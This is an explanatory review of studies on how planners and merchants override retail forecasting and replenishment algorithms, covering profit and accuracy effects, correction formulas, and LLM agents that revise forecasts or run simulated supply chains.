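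In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested the effect of letting merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it to make decisions. Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm worked without the merchants' input.

Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix lists 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, managed by 24 merchants. Judging by the group averages, the algorithm alone handled about one product in seven. The two groups had similar margins, stock levels and supplier sizes before the experiment, and only the difference in markup was close to statistically significant. The merchants' advantage persisted when the researchers assumed different costs of holding stock, left out products with no sales or trimmed the most extreme profits. But with only 24 merchants,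 a few unusually good merchants could account for much of the gain.

During the experiment, the company added the average part to about 5 shops and removed it from about 21. Both experiments therefore seem to concern where the company stocked a part rather than how many units it reordered each week. A planner who knows where a part will sell may still be poor at judging how many units to order each week.

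The two experiments probably took place at the same company, but the researchers do not name it. In a working-paper version of the 2020 study, they describe it as an "automobile spare-parts retailer", which fits the 2025 description, and Kesavan and Kushwaha worked on both studies. However, the same description would fit several large chains.

### Where changing the forecast paid

Almost all the profit from changing forecasts came from a minority of parts. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by gross margin, calculated as units sold in the previous year times the margin per unit. The effects below are in standard deviations of profit.

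| Parts, ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of letting merchants change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 61.7% | Gain of 0.495 |
| Next 10 per cent | 21.0% | Gain of 0.233 |
| Next 10 per cent | 8.5% | Gain of 0.071 |
| Next 30 per cent | 6.2% | No clear effect |
| Next 30 per cent | 2.5% | Losses of 0.006 to 0.041 |
| Bottom 10 per cent | 0.2% | No clear effect |

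If merchants had reviewed only the top 30 per cent, the total gain would have been about 7 per cent larger, and they would have reviewed about 5,200 forecasts instead of 17,500. The company could have made this selection in advance, because the ranking uses the previous year's figures. The calculation probably understates the benefit, since it assumes that merchants would not have used the time they saved to review the remaining parts better.

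The merchants did not make this selection themselves. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82 per cent of high-margin parts and 79 per cent of low-margin ones, though their changes to high-margin parts were larger, averaging 17 per cent against 13 per cent. The override-value formula implies that when correcting an error gains little, even a modest rate of spoiled decisions makes review unprofitable.

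Merchants' changes again helped most with parts in their growth stage, reducing the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35. The error for established parts stayed at about 2.25. This result is in the same direction as the 2020 experiment's, but its size is uncertain because only 521 parts were in their growth stage, and the algorithm probably handled only about 80 of those alone.

### Better forecasts and better profits

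A change to a forecast can add error even when the person making it knows something useful. Kesavan and colleagues call the algorithm's forecast error *ε* and the merchant's change *η*. The variance of the error after the change is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*)

The covariance, cov(*ε*, *η*), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The term var(*η*) is the noise that their changes add, and it can never be negative. Changes therefore make the error less variable only if

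cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½var(*η*)

Suppose the algorithm is always 20 units wrong, equally often too high and too low, and a merchant moves every forecast by 10 units. A move in the right direction cuts the error to 10, and one in the wrong direction raises it to 30. If the merchant is right 60 per cent of the time, the average squared error rises from 400 to 420. The merchant has to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time to improve the forecasts.

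The merchants in the experiment passed this test comfortably. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the variance fell by 1,768. The average forecast hardly changed, so the merchants' contribution must have come from knowing which individual forecasts were wrong rather than from raising or lowering all of them.

Merchants raised profit significantly more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small suppliers, but their improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. They reduced the average squared error from 1.64 to 1.49 for parts from large suppliers and from 3.12 to 3.04 for parts from small suppliers. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

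Accuracy statistics may give a cheap part as much weight as an expensive one. Suppose the forecasts for a brake caliper and a plastic clip are both 10 units too low, and the shop loses every sale it has not forecast. A merchant raises the caliper forecast by 5 units and lowers the clip forecast by 4. The average squared error rises from 100 to 110.5, but the shop earns 196 euros more because it sells 5 more calipers at a margin of 40 euros each and 4 fewer clips at a margin of 1 euro each. A manager who assessed merchants on forecast accuracy would give this merchant a lower rating for these changes.

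Merchants may also learn more from large suppliers. Dayton Steele, one of the researchers, says in the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert* that retail managers who have close relationships with vendors may receive information that analytics models lack. This would explain why merchants helped more with these parts, but not why the improvement is missing from the accuracy figures.

### Inputs against outputs

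Overriding the tool's decisions lost money, while changing the forecast made money. The results for older products give some support to the view that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its output alone. Merchants who overrode decisions lowered profit on mature parts, whereas merchants who changed forecasts raised it on established parts with high margins. A difference in the share of growing products cannot easily explain this contrast.

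But the experiments differed in more than the point of intervention. The 2020 study concerned removing parts, while shops in the 2025 study also added them. The software, the products and the merchants may also have changed between the studies. If the retailer was the same, it may have learned from the earlier losses and instructed its merchants accordingly. A direct test would divide one range of products into three groups over the same months and allow no changes in the first, changes to forecasts in the second and changes to final decisions in the third. Without such a test, the two car-parts results make the case for intervening at the inputs plausible but don't prove it.

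There is good reason to expect better results when merchants enter what they know as demand than when they change the order. Suppose a merchant hears that a chain of garages is about to switch to a certain brake pad. If the merchant enters this as demand, the algorithm can still account for the goods in transit, the lead time and the cost of unsold stock. A merchant who changes the order has to weigh all of these mentally, and the planner with the lamps showed how easily people forget what is already on its way.

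The same arrangement magnifies mistakes. In the jacket shop, the stock target covers three weeks of forecast sales, so raising the weekly forecast by 30 jackets adds 90 to the target. The shop needs that stock if the planner is right, but if the planner raised the forecast only out of anxiety, the shop is left with 90 unwanted jackets. Adding 30 to a single order would have left only 30.

Whether a value is an input or an output depends on the algorithm in question. The merchants in the 2025 study changed the input of an inventory algorithm, but that input was itself the output of a forecasting method. Other research suggests that people often adjust such forecasts badly. In one of the online experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Many blended their own estimate with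 the algorithm's, which increased the prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. When the researchers steered participants towards adjusting only for information the algorithm lacked, the error fell by 34 per cent.

What a firm asks its planners may therefore matter as much as when they intervene. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information only they have, instead of asking for a complete forecast. A complete forecast contains all the random error in a person's judgment, including error about things the algorithm already estimates well.

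Software can also learn how much weight to give a person's judgment. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a field study, found that training a model on both human judgments and its own predictions gave more accurate forecasts than either letting people adjust the model's output or simply feeding their judgments into a model.

### How much involvement a forecast needs

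In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) compared three degrees of human involvement at a multinational maker of consumer goods. The company forecast weekly demand for the 1,888 products it supplied to one of China's largest online retailers. Its software combined a neural network with a standard statistical method and worked in six steps, from checking the retailer's product codes to releasing the final forecast.

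For 873 products, the software carried out all six steps alone. For 746, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps: estimating how demand would divide among regions, and deciding how much weight to give the company's own forecast and the retailer's. For the remaining 269, they took part in every step. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience, and nobody told them about the experimental groups. They could ask colleagues about promotions, factory changes or other customers' priorities.

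The figures below are forecast errors relative to actual demand, so lower is better. "New" products had been on the market for less than six months.

| Human involvement | New, 13 weeks ahead | New, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Two steps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.31 |
| All six steps | 2.23 | 1.99 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

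When forecasters intervened in all six steps, the long-range error halved for established products but more than doubled for new ones. Two weeks ahead, intervening in two steps improved forecasts for established products, but intervening in all six removed the benefit. For new products, intervening in two steps made no significant difference at either horizon. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people add the most value when the horizon is long and uncertainty is low, and the least when the horizon is short and uncertainty is high.

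Revilla and colleagues describe the assignment of products as random, but the trial was not fully randomised. They capped the number of products in the most demanding group to limit the forecasters' workload, then matched the groups statistically on price, turnover, market segment and product category. The cap would not bias the comparison if chance also decided which products it excluded. Otherwise, the comparison is valid only if those four characteristics capture every difference that matters. A product with an unreliable factory, for example, could have the same price and turnover as its match but be much harder to forecast.

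The timing also makes the results hard to interpret. The software and the forecasters worked together for 50 weeks, but the analysis uses only the results for the last week, in April 2020. Thirteen-week forecasts around that date extend into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The experienced forecasters may have been good at long-range forecasting in general, or at recognising that the spring of 2020 would be unusual.

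The label "low uncertainty" also fits the data on established products poorly. When forecasting thirteen weeks ahead, the software alone made larger errors on established products than on new ones, which is inconsistent with the usual explanation that a long sales history makes a product easy to predict. The forecasters may have been correcting a weakness in this particular software's long-range forecasts.

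The results for new products seem to contradict those from car parts, where merchants helped most with growing products. But a car part can still be growing years after its launch, when it has some sales history, while a consumer product in its first months may give people nothing solid to reason from. Revilla and colleagues also measured forecast error, not profit, and the car-parts results show that the two don't always improve together. A firm with many new products should probably test its own planners before adopting either rule.

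### Orders that buyers could not change

Buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had been free to ignore the software's recommendations. The company then tried a replenishment system for some products whose orders buyers could not override. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system reduced both stock levels and the share of products out of stock.

Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes a small test at a Shanghai supermarket in April 2020. A competition between human buyers and algorithms followed at the online shop Tmall Mart from August 2020 to November 2021. The algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. A more advanced version also modelled how suppliers would respond to an order.

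That response mattered during lockdowns, when buyers placed larger orders and still ran out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of an order of twice the normal size that takes 30 per cent longer to arrive and comes 20 per cent less complete. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day, has 100 in stock, and normally receives 100 more after 10 days. A worried buyer orders 200 instead. The shop runs out on day 10 and loses 30 sales before the delivery arrives on day 13, with 160 units, enough for 16 days. The larger order has led to both a shortage and a surplus, and the supplier sees demand double. Liu and colleagues found that the algorithms avoided much of this because they detected the change in suppliers' behaviour.

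This is evidence against the common belief that people should take over whenever conditions become unusual. During a lockdown, the buyers knew conditions were unusual, and knowing this made their orders worse. They lacked an estimate of how suppliers would react to thousands of other worried buyers.

The company handed all its slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, to algorithms, which by the end of the study replenished more than half of Tmall Mart's products. People still managed fast-moving goods, such as toilet paper, and products with frequent promotions or price changes, which require coordination with the marketing department. Buyers also continued to deal with suppliers, who may pass on information in conversation that no model receives. Each buyer had managed up to several thousand products, and that number fell by 70 per cent.

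The researchers estimate that, for goods with sales of $10 million a day, the simpler algorithm could increase annual profit by $19 million, or about 0.5 per cent of annual sales, and the more advanced one by $31 million, or about 0.8 per cent.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the car-parts experiments. Chicago Booth describes a competition rather than a random division of products, so the buyers' goods may have been harder to manage in a lockdown. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. The company also seems to have introduced better algorithms at the same time as it removed the power to override them, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Buyers who could see the supplier model's predictions might have panicked less and kept their authority.

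### Recommendations in convenience stores

For *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a convenience store chain to give managers in some shops a system they were free to ignore, while other shops continued as before. The software was basic and forecast demand from an average of recent sales.

Shops with the system ordered earlier and in smaller quantities. Service levels improved by 2.9 per cent without extra stock. Ordering earlier raises average stock and ordering smaller quantities lowers it, so the two changes can offset each other. Managers also spent 36.5 per cent less time on ordering.

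Managers still made many changes. They often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews, they said they expected demand to rise before the system could detect it. They tended to postpone orders for slow-selling items because they feared being left with the stock. Li and colleagues conclude that managers' freedom to change orders complements a simple algorithm.

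*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same project and takes a much less favourable view. It reports that managers followed the recommendations least when the algorithm was most precise and most when it was least precise. It suggests that managers trust themselves when demand is steady and the task looks easy, but turn to the software when demand is erratic and they feel unsure. The abstract calls this a "compliance trap", since the software needs least help when demand is steady.

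The experiment does not show which of these views is right, because it varied who received recommendations and not who could override them. It supports the claim that managers with recommendations did better than managers without them. The evidence that the managers' changes helped comes from the pattern of those changes and the managers' explanations, and an anxious manager would explain them much as a well-informed one would. Locking the orders in a random third of the shops, so that managers could not change them, would settle whether the changes helped. Non-experimental studies face the same difficulty. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes one in which researchers had to judge which overrides were mistakes without a group of locked decisions for comparison.

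### Software that expects to be overridden

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that warehouse packers at Alibaba departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. In slides about the study, Christina Imdahl adds that about three quarters of the box changes were to a larger box, and that packing then took about 50 per cent longer.

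Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes packers find a better solution because they have information the software lacks, for instance that a soft toy will not fold as its measurements suggest. At other times, the instructions are too intricate to follow exactly, or the packer does not want to. An algorithm may find a way to fit nine items into a small box with a few millimetres to spare, but a packer with a queue of parcels may give up after the second attempt.

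The researchers changed the packers' instructions but left them free to override those instructions. Their new algorithm used past behaviour to predict which packages would make a packer switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of its kind.

Packers moved 23.8 per cent of the packages the new algorithm targeted to a larger box, down from 29.5 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports a potential saving of more than $2.6 million a year. Packers still switched boxes about four fifths as often as before, so the algorithm had accounted for only some of their reasons for switching.

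Learning from overrides in this way suits a warehouse, where a wrong guess wastes some cardboard and a few seconds. It would be riskier in replenishment. If software learned that planners always add 20 per cent before a holiday, it could start adding it automatically, whether or not the extra stock had ever sold. Sun and colleagues could check their predictions against packing time within minutes, but a retailer would have to wait until the end of the season and would need some orders without the extra 20 per cent for comparison.

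### Disasters, safety and newer AI agents

These experiments measure the effects of overrides on frequent events better than on rare ones. Suppose a serious ordering failure occurs at each warehouse once in ten years on average, and a firm runs a one-year experiment in 20 warehouses, half of them with the power to override. The firm can expect one failure in the group without that power. Even if people prevent half of all such failures, the expected difference between the groups is only half a failure, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. During the lockdowns, Alibaba had a rare opportunity to observe people and algorithms in a large disruption, but one pandemic is little evidence of how either would handle altered stock records or a burnt-out factory.

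None of the experiments deals with safety; they measure profit, forecast error, service and working time. A retailer can stop some merchants from changing forecasts and accept the lost sales, but a plant cannot ethically disconnect the stop buttons on half its machines to measure their effect on safety. A merchant's record with brake pads is also no guide to how quickly an operator would notice a pressure vessel overheating.

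The software in these studies produced a forecast, a stocking decision, an order or a packing instruction. The AI agents of 2026 can carry out a whole purchase, negotiate and give reasons for what they do, so a supervisor may have to intervene halfway through a task, despite a persuasive explanation. No experiment described here tested that. The merchants' advantage may also shrink. It seems to have come largely from information the forecasting software never received, and an agent that reads the supplier's emails will have some of it. The agent will still lack what merchants hear in conversation with suppliers, unless they pass it on.

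## Company records of how planners change automated decisions

Few companies run experiments on their planners, but their systems often record what the software proposed, what a person changed and what customers then bought. These records cover far more decisions than most experiments do, and the decisions were made under ordinary working conditions. However, because the planners chose which decisions to change, it is hard to tell what effect their changes had.

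### Orders moved to quieter days

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five shops of a supermarket chain. Software proposed the orders, and store managers could change them. The managers consistently brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. How much they did this depended on characteristics of the product, including its shelf space, demand uncertainty, and case size relative to average sales.

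Van Donselaar and colleagues argue that the managers considered two things the software left out, the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. Suppose the software schedules 300 cases for Wednesday and 600 for Friday, and staff can shelve 450 a day before overtime starts. A manager moves 150 of Friday's cases to Wednesday. If storing a case costs 2 cents a day and shelving it in overtime costs an extra euro, the change adds 6 euros in storage and saves 150 euros in overtime. Software that counts only storage costs would treat this override as a mistake.

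The planner who learned of the lost jackets would have supplied a missing fact, whereas these managers corrected the objective, meaning the costs and benefits that the software weighs. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) lists both kinds of reason for departing from a machine's advice, along with a general distrust of algorithms. A log that holds only the proposed and final quantities does not show which reason applied. Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of changes, because a manager who simply distrusted the software would have little reason to treat products differently according to case size and shelf space.

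The researchers then used regression to estimate how product characteristics affected the managers' changes, and adjusted the software's proposals accordingly. This follows an older idea in management research that managers' rules are often sensible on average but applied inconsistently, so a formula fitted to their past decisions can outperform them. The adjusted orders spread the shelving work more evenly than the managers' own orders did, with similar average stock.

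An even workload suits the staff as well as the company, so a formula that copies managers' decisions may include choices made for their own convenience. Adding an estimated handling cost to the software's objective would be more transparent, because the company could check the estimate against wages. How often people accept a system's proposals can be a misleading measure of its quality, since more acceptance in these shops could have meant more overtime. RELEX Solutions, which sells replenishment software, suggests tracking the share of order proposals that people approve.

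### Measuring what a change adds

Forecasts are easier to assess than orders, because later sales show how far off both the software and the planner were. Forecast value added is the reduction in error that a step in the forecasting process achieves. For a planner's change to one forecast, it is

value added = |software's forecast − actual sales| − |planner's forecast − actual sales|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each error counts. In the table below, the kettle's figures come from an example in Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), and the rest are invented.

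| Product | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Heater | 400 | 300 | 280 | 120 | 20 | +100 |
| Fan | 200 | 260 | 215 | 15 | 45 | −30 |
| Lamp | 500 | 520 | 540 | 40 | 20 | +20 |

The planner moved the kettle forecast in the wrong direction. The fan forecast was 15 too low, so the planner was right to raise it, but adding 60 left it 45 too high. A change reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed.

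The planner's changes cut the mean error per product from 48.75 to 38.75 units but raised the median error from 30 to 32.5. If the heater is excluded, the changes would have raised the mean error. A company that looks at only the mean or only the median could reach the wrong conclusion about its planners.

### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

Much of the later research builds on *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a study of four British-based companies. The detailed figures below come from its working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). The researchers collected about 66,000 forecasts, each with the software's figure, the final figure and the actual outcome.

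Planners changed 63 per cent of forecasts at a pharmaceutical company, 92 per cent at a food company and 61 per cent at a maker of household products. At a retailer, they changed 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in another. Available time probably explains much of the difference between the retailer and the other companies. According to Fildes and Goodwin, the retailer's four forecasters faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week, while the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on review meetings.

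The table gives average errors as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme values. The "no-change" forecast repeats the last period's sales.

| Forecasts | No-change forecast | Software | After the planner's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, left alone | 37.5% | 60.5% | – |
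| Retailer, raised | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, left alone | 17.5% | 19.3% | – |

Lowering forecasts reduced the average error in both groups, and raising them increased it. At the manufacturers, a few very bad increases caused much of the rise in average error, while the median error of raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent. The retailer's planners improved the forecasts they lowered, but repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate still, so part of their apparent skill was making up for poor software.

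The manufacturers' planners reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points across all their changes. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have raised this gain to more than 20 points, but that figure matches the gain on lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin consider such a ban unrealistic for most companies because planners need to allow for promotions.

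Of the manufacturers' changes, 34 per cent of increases and 28 per cent of cuts were in the wrong direction. The researchers found little sign that this happened because planners were right about a promotion but wrong about its timing. If that were the reason, the next change should usually have been right, but a third of the manufacturers' next changes after a wrong-way change were also in the wrong direction.

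Planners named promotions as the main reason for changes at every company except the pharmaceutical one, and also mentioned prices, weather and stock levels. Some changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspect planners wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they tire. None of the four companies recorded reasons in a way that let planners learn from them, although 69 per cent of companies in a separate survey said they kept such records.

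### Forecasts that were really stock targets

At the retailer, 83 per cent of upward changes were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold instead of how much customers would buy. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 so that the shop would run out only if demand was unusually high. Comparing the raised forecast with actual sales then makes a sensible reserve look like a forecasting error.

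The shop can still end up paying for two reserves if the ordering software treats 550 as expected demand and adds its own reserve. Like the supermarket managers, these planners had a goal that the forecast did not represent, but here the remedy is to keep the forecast and the reserve as separate figures.

Planners may find this separation difficult even when a company asks for it. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. During promotions, participants who saw a high target for product availability tended to forecast too much demand. The paper cites earlier experiments in which such targets influenced forecasters who had been told to predict only the most likely demand.

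### What six studies show together

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, used one method to analyze about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Increases were more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones.

Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a range of 16.5 to 84.4 per cent from an earlier version of the reanalysis, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. A company therefore cannot assume that its planners are close to the average.

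Improving just over half of the products is slightly better than chance. Moving unbiased forecasts up or down at random would improve fewer than half, because some changes in the right direction would overshoot. But the 2025 reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked, which is the usual argument for letting them intervene. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. In a 2024 talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin said planners may make changes because of, for example, a large error in the previous forecast or a bias towards optimism.

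The share of products also says little about profit, which in the car-parts experiment on forecasts came mostly from a minority of parts.

### Correcting the planner's correction

If planners make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, software can adjust for it. The 2025 reanalysis found that a debiasing procedure improved the forecasts planners had changed. The four-company study had already tested a simple procedure of this kind:

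corrected forecast = *a* × software's forecast + *b* × planner's change

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from past forecasts and sales, separately for each company and for increases and cuts. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, and a planner raises a forecast from 500 to 600, the correction keeps 40% of the increase and gives a forecast of 540. The planner still chooses the direction and rough size of the change, and the company's records determine how much of it to keep.

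They fitted the formula to about 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. The average errors in the test were:

| Forecasts | Software | After the planner's change | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

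When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the correction mainly removed the error they had added, so the average error was about the same as the software's. It improved the lowered forecasts only a little, because planners had already judged the size of the cuts well. The retailer's forecasts improved in both cases, but part of the improvement may come from *a*, which corrects the software's own bias.

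Simpler rules were less reliable. Halving every change reduced the average error of raised forecasts but made useful cuts less effective. Blocking the smallest half of changes would save planners time, but it did not generally improve accuracy and increased the average error of lowered forecasts.

Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters could respond to the correction by losing motivation or distorting their figures to get around it. A planner who knows that the software applies only 40 per cent of every increase can enter an increase of 250 to obtain one of 100. The company would have to re-estimate the formula regularly and watch for such behaviour.

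*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) found, in two company cases with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but poor at judging the size of an increase. A method built on these strengths needed much less human involvement and performed about as well as more traditional forecasting. In an online experiment, it cut planning time by 38 per cent.

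### Changes to AI forecasts in grocery shops

The software in the four-company study used simple statistical methods, so the study's results may not apply to AI forecasting. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) analysed 30 million AI forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Each forecast was for one product in one shop on one day in 2019.

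Planners changed roughly 5 per cent of the automated forecasts, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the German university where two of the researchers worked. That is about 1.5 million changes in a year. Only half of the changes improved the forecast, and on average they did not increase accuracy. Price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced which forecasts planners changed.

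The difference between increases and cuts appeared again. Large increases, such as doubling the AI forecast, were more common but often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Planners also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the AI forecast already included. For example, if the system raises an ice-cream forecast from 100 to 150 because of a heatwave, a planner who adds another 50 for the same heatwave has counted it twice. Listing the factors behind each forecast on screen would make this mistake easier to avoid.

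When planners had knowledge the system could not access, such as of a local event or a competitor's actions, the chance that their changes improved the forecast rose above 70 per cent. This suggests asking planners to report such events instead of reviewing forecasts in general. The retailer would still need to test that policy, because the pattern may be weaker in future changes.

Planners also respond to how accurate the software has been. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to AI forecasting. Managers made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, which is appropriate if there is less to correct, but they reacted more strongly to errors from AI systems than to similar errors from traditional ones. The researchers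 attribute this to disappointed expectations. A company may therefore see a burst of unnecessary changes after a new AI system's first obvious mistake.

### Why changed and unchanged decisions are hard to compare

Planners choose to change forecasts for products with promotions, strange sales figures or recent errors, and these products are often harder to forecast. Because of this selection problem, a company cannot judge its planners by comparing the forecasts they changed with those they left alone.

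The four-company figures show how misleading that comparison can be. At the retailer, planners who lowered forecasts cut the average error from the software's 40.9 per cent to 28.5 per cent. Their changes seem harmful only because the forecasts they left alone had an average error of 19.3 per cent. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts made them worse, but the increases seem helpful because the raised forecasts ended with an error of 39.6 per cent, against 60.5 per cent for untouched ones.

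Forecast value added avoids this mistake by comparing two forecasts of the same sales. It still covers only the cases planners chose, so it cannot show how well they would do if the company asked them to review everything. It also leaves out errors they overlooked, some of which may reflect automation bias.

Comparing the error for a product before and after a planner intervenes can also overstate the planner's effect. Suppose the software is usually off by about 20 units, but one week it is off by 60 by chance. The planner steps in, and the next week's error is 20. The planner appears to have removed 40 units of error, but the software would probably have returned to its usual accuracy anyway.

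Even the recorded sales can depend on the planner's decision. Suppose customers want 100 jackets and the software forecasts 100, but a planner cuts the forecast to 70 and the shop stocks only 70. It sells 70, so the planner's forecast looks perfect and the software's looks 30 too high. Reserve stock makes this less likely, but where shops run out, sales records will make cuts look more accurate than they were. Part of the advantage of downward changes in these studies could come from this, so companies should check whether the advantage holds on days when the product never ran out.

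Because of these problems, records alone cannot establish what overrides are worth. The car-parts study *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* notes that causal evidence on profit had been missing, and provides it by controlling which forecasts merchants could change.

### Records of AI agents at work

AI agents have begun to make the kinds of changes planners make. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which an agent revises a statistical forecast using holidays, past events and other context. The agent can make only defined changes to a copy of the forecast, such as multiplying the figures for a range of dates, and cannot alter the original or past sales. The system logs each change with the evidence for it.

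In one test, the system forecast daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival in February 2026. The original forecast kept sales at ordinary levels through the holiday, but they fell sharply, and its average error for that period was 263 per cent. The agent used previous years' festivals to revise the forecast and reduced the error to 33 per cent. The improvement was large, but the original forecast was weak and the result covers only one route and one holiday. The test also did not compare the agent with an experienced planner, who would have known about the festival too.

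The log has features that the four companies' records lacked. It keeps the original forecast and the reasons for each change, so a supervisor can calculate forecast value added for every type of revision. The system also compares the original and revised forecasts with actual sales and stores the lesson for later use. However, Liao and colleagues evaluate forecast errors and the agent's revisions, but not how often staff accept or reject those revisions.

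None of the records described here includes how often people review, reject or interrupt agents that buy goods or arrange transport. A low rejection rate could mean that the agent is good or that its reviewers are inattentive, so a useful record would also include how long each review took, what the agent would have done without the intervention, and what happened afterwards. For interruptions, it would also need the state of the unfinished task, because stopping an agent after it has cancelled one lorry but before it has booked another can leave the goods stranded.

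## Simulated supply chains run by AI agents

Company records do not yet show how AI agents behave when they place orders on their own, so researchers have put agents in charge of simulated supply chains. Researchers can run the same weeks of demand many times and count how often an agent that usually orders sensibly places a ruinous order. Most of these simulations have no human supervisor, so they show mistakes that a supervisor would need to catch but do not test whether one would.

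### The beer game and its human players

Most of the simulations adapt MIT's beer game. Four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides only how much beer to order from its supplier or, at the factory, how much to brew. Each case in stock costs a firm 50 cents a week, and each case it owes its customer costs a dollar a week. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

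Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the game to study how people cope with these delays. In the 1987 working-paper version, which gives the figures below, customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5 onwards. That single increase pushed the factories' orders to an average peak of 32 cases. The 11 teams of students and executives had costs about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

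The main cause was that players neglected goods they had already ordered, the same error the planner made with the lamps. Sterman fitted an ordering formula to each player's decisions and found that, on average, players took account of only 34 per cent of the beer on its way to them. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. One factory manager ignored the beer on order completely and tried to close about two thirds of the gap between actual and desired stock every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this manager's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory's stock peaked at 69 cases. On another team, the factory manager counted everything on order, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

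Afterwards, most players believed customer demand had risen and then collapsed. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, although the swings came from their own orders. A supervisor who made the same mistake would keep adjusting the forecast and leave the ordering rule unchanged.

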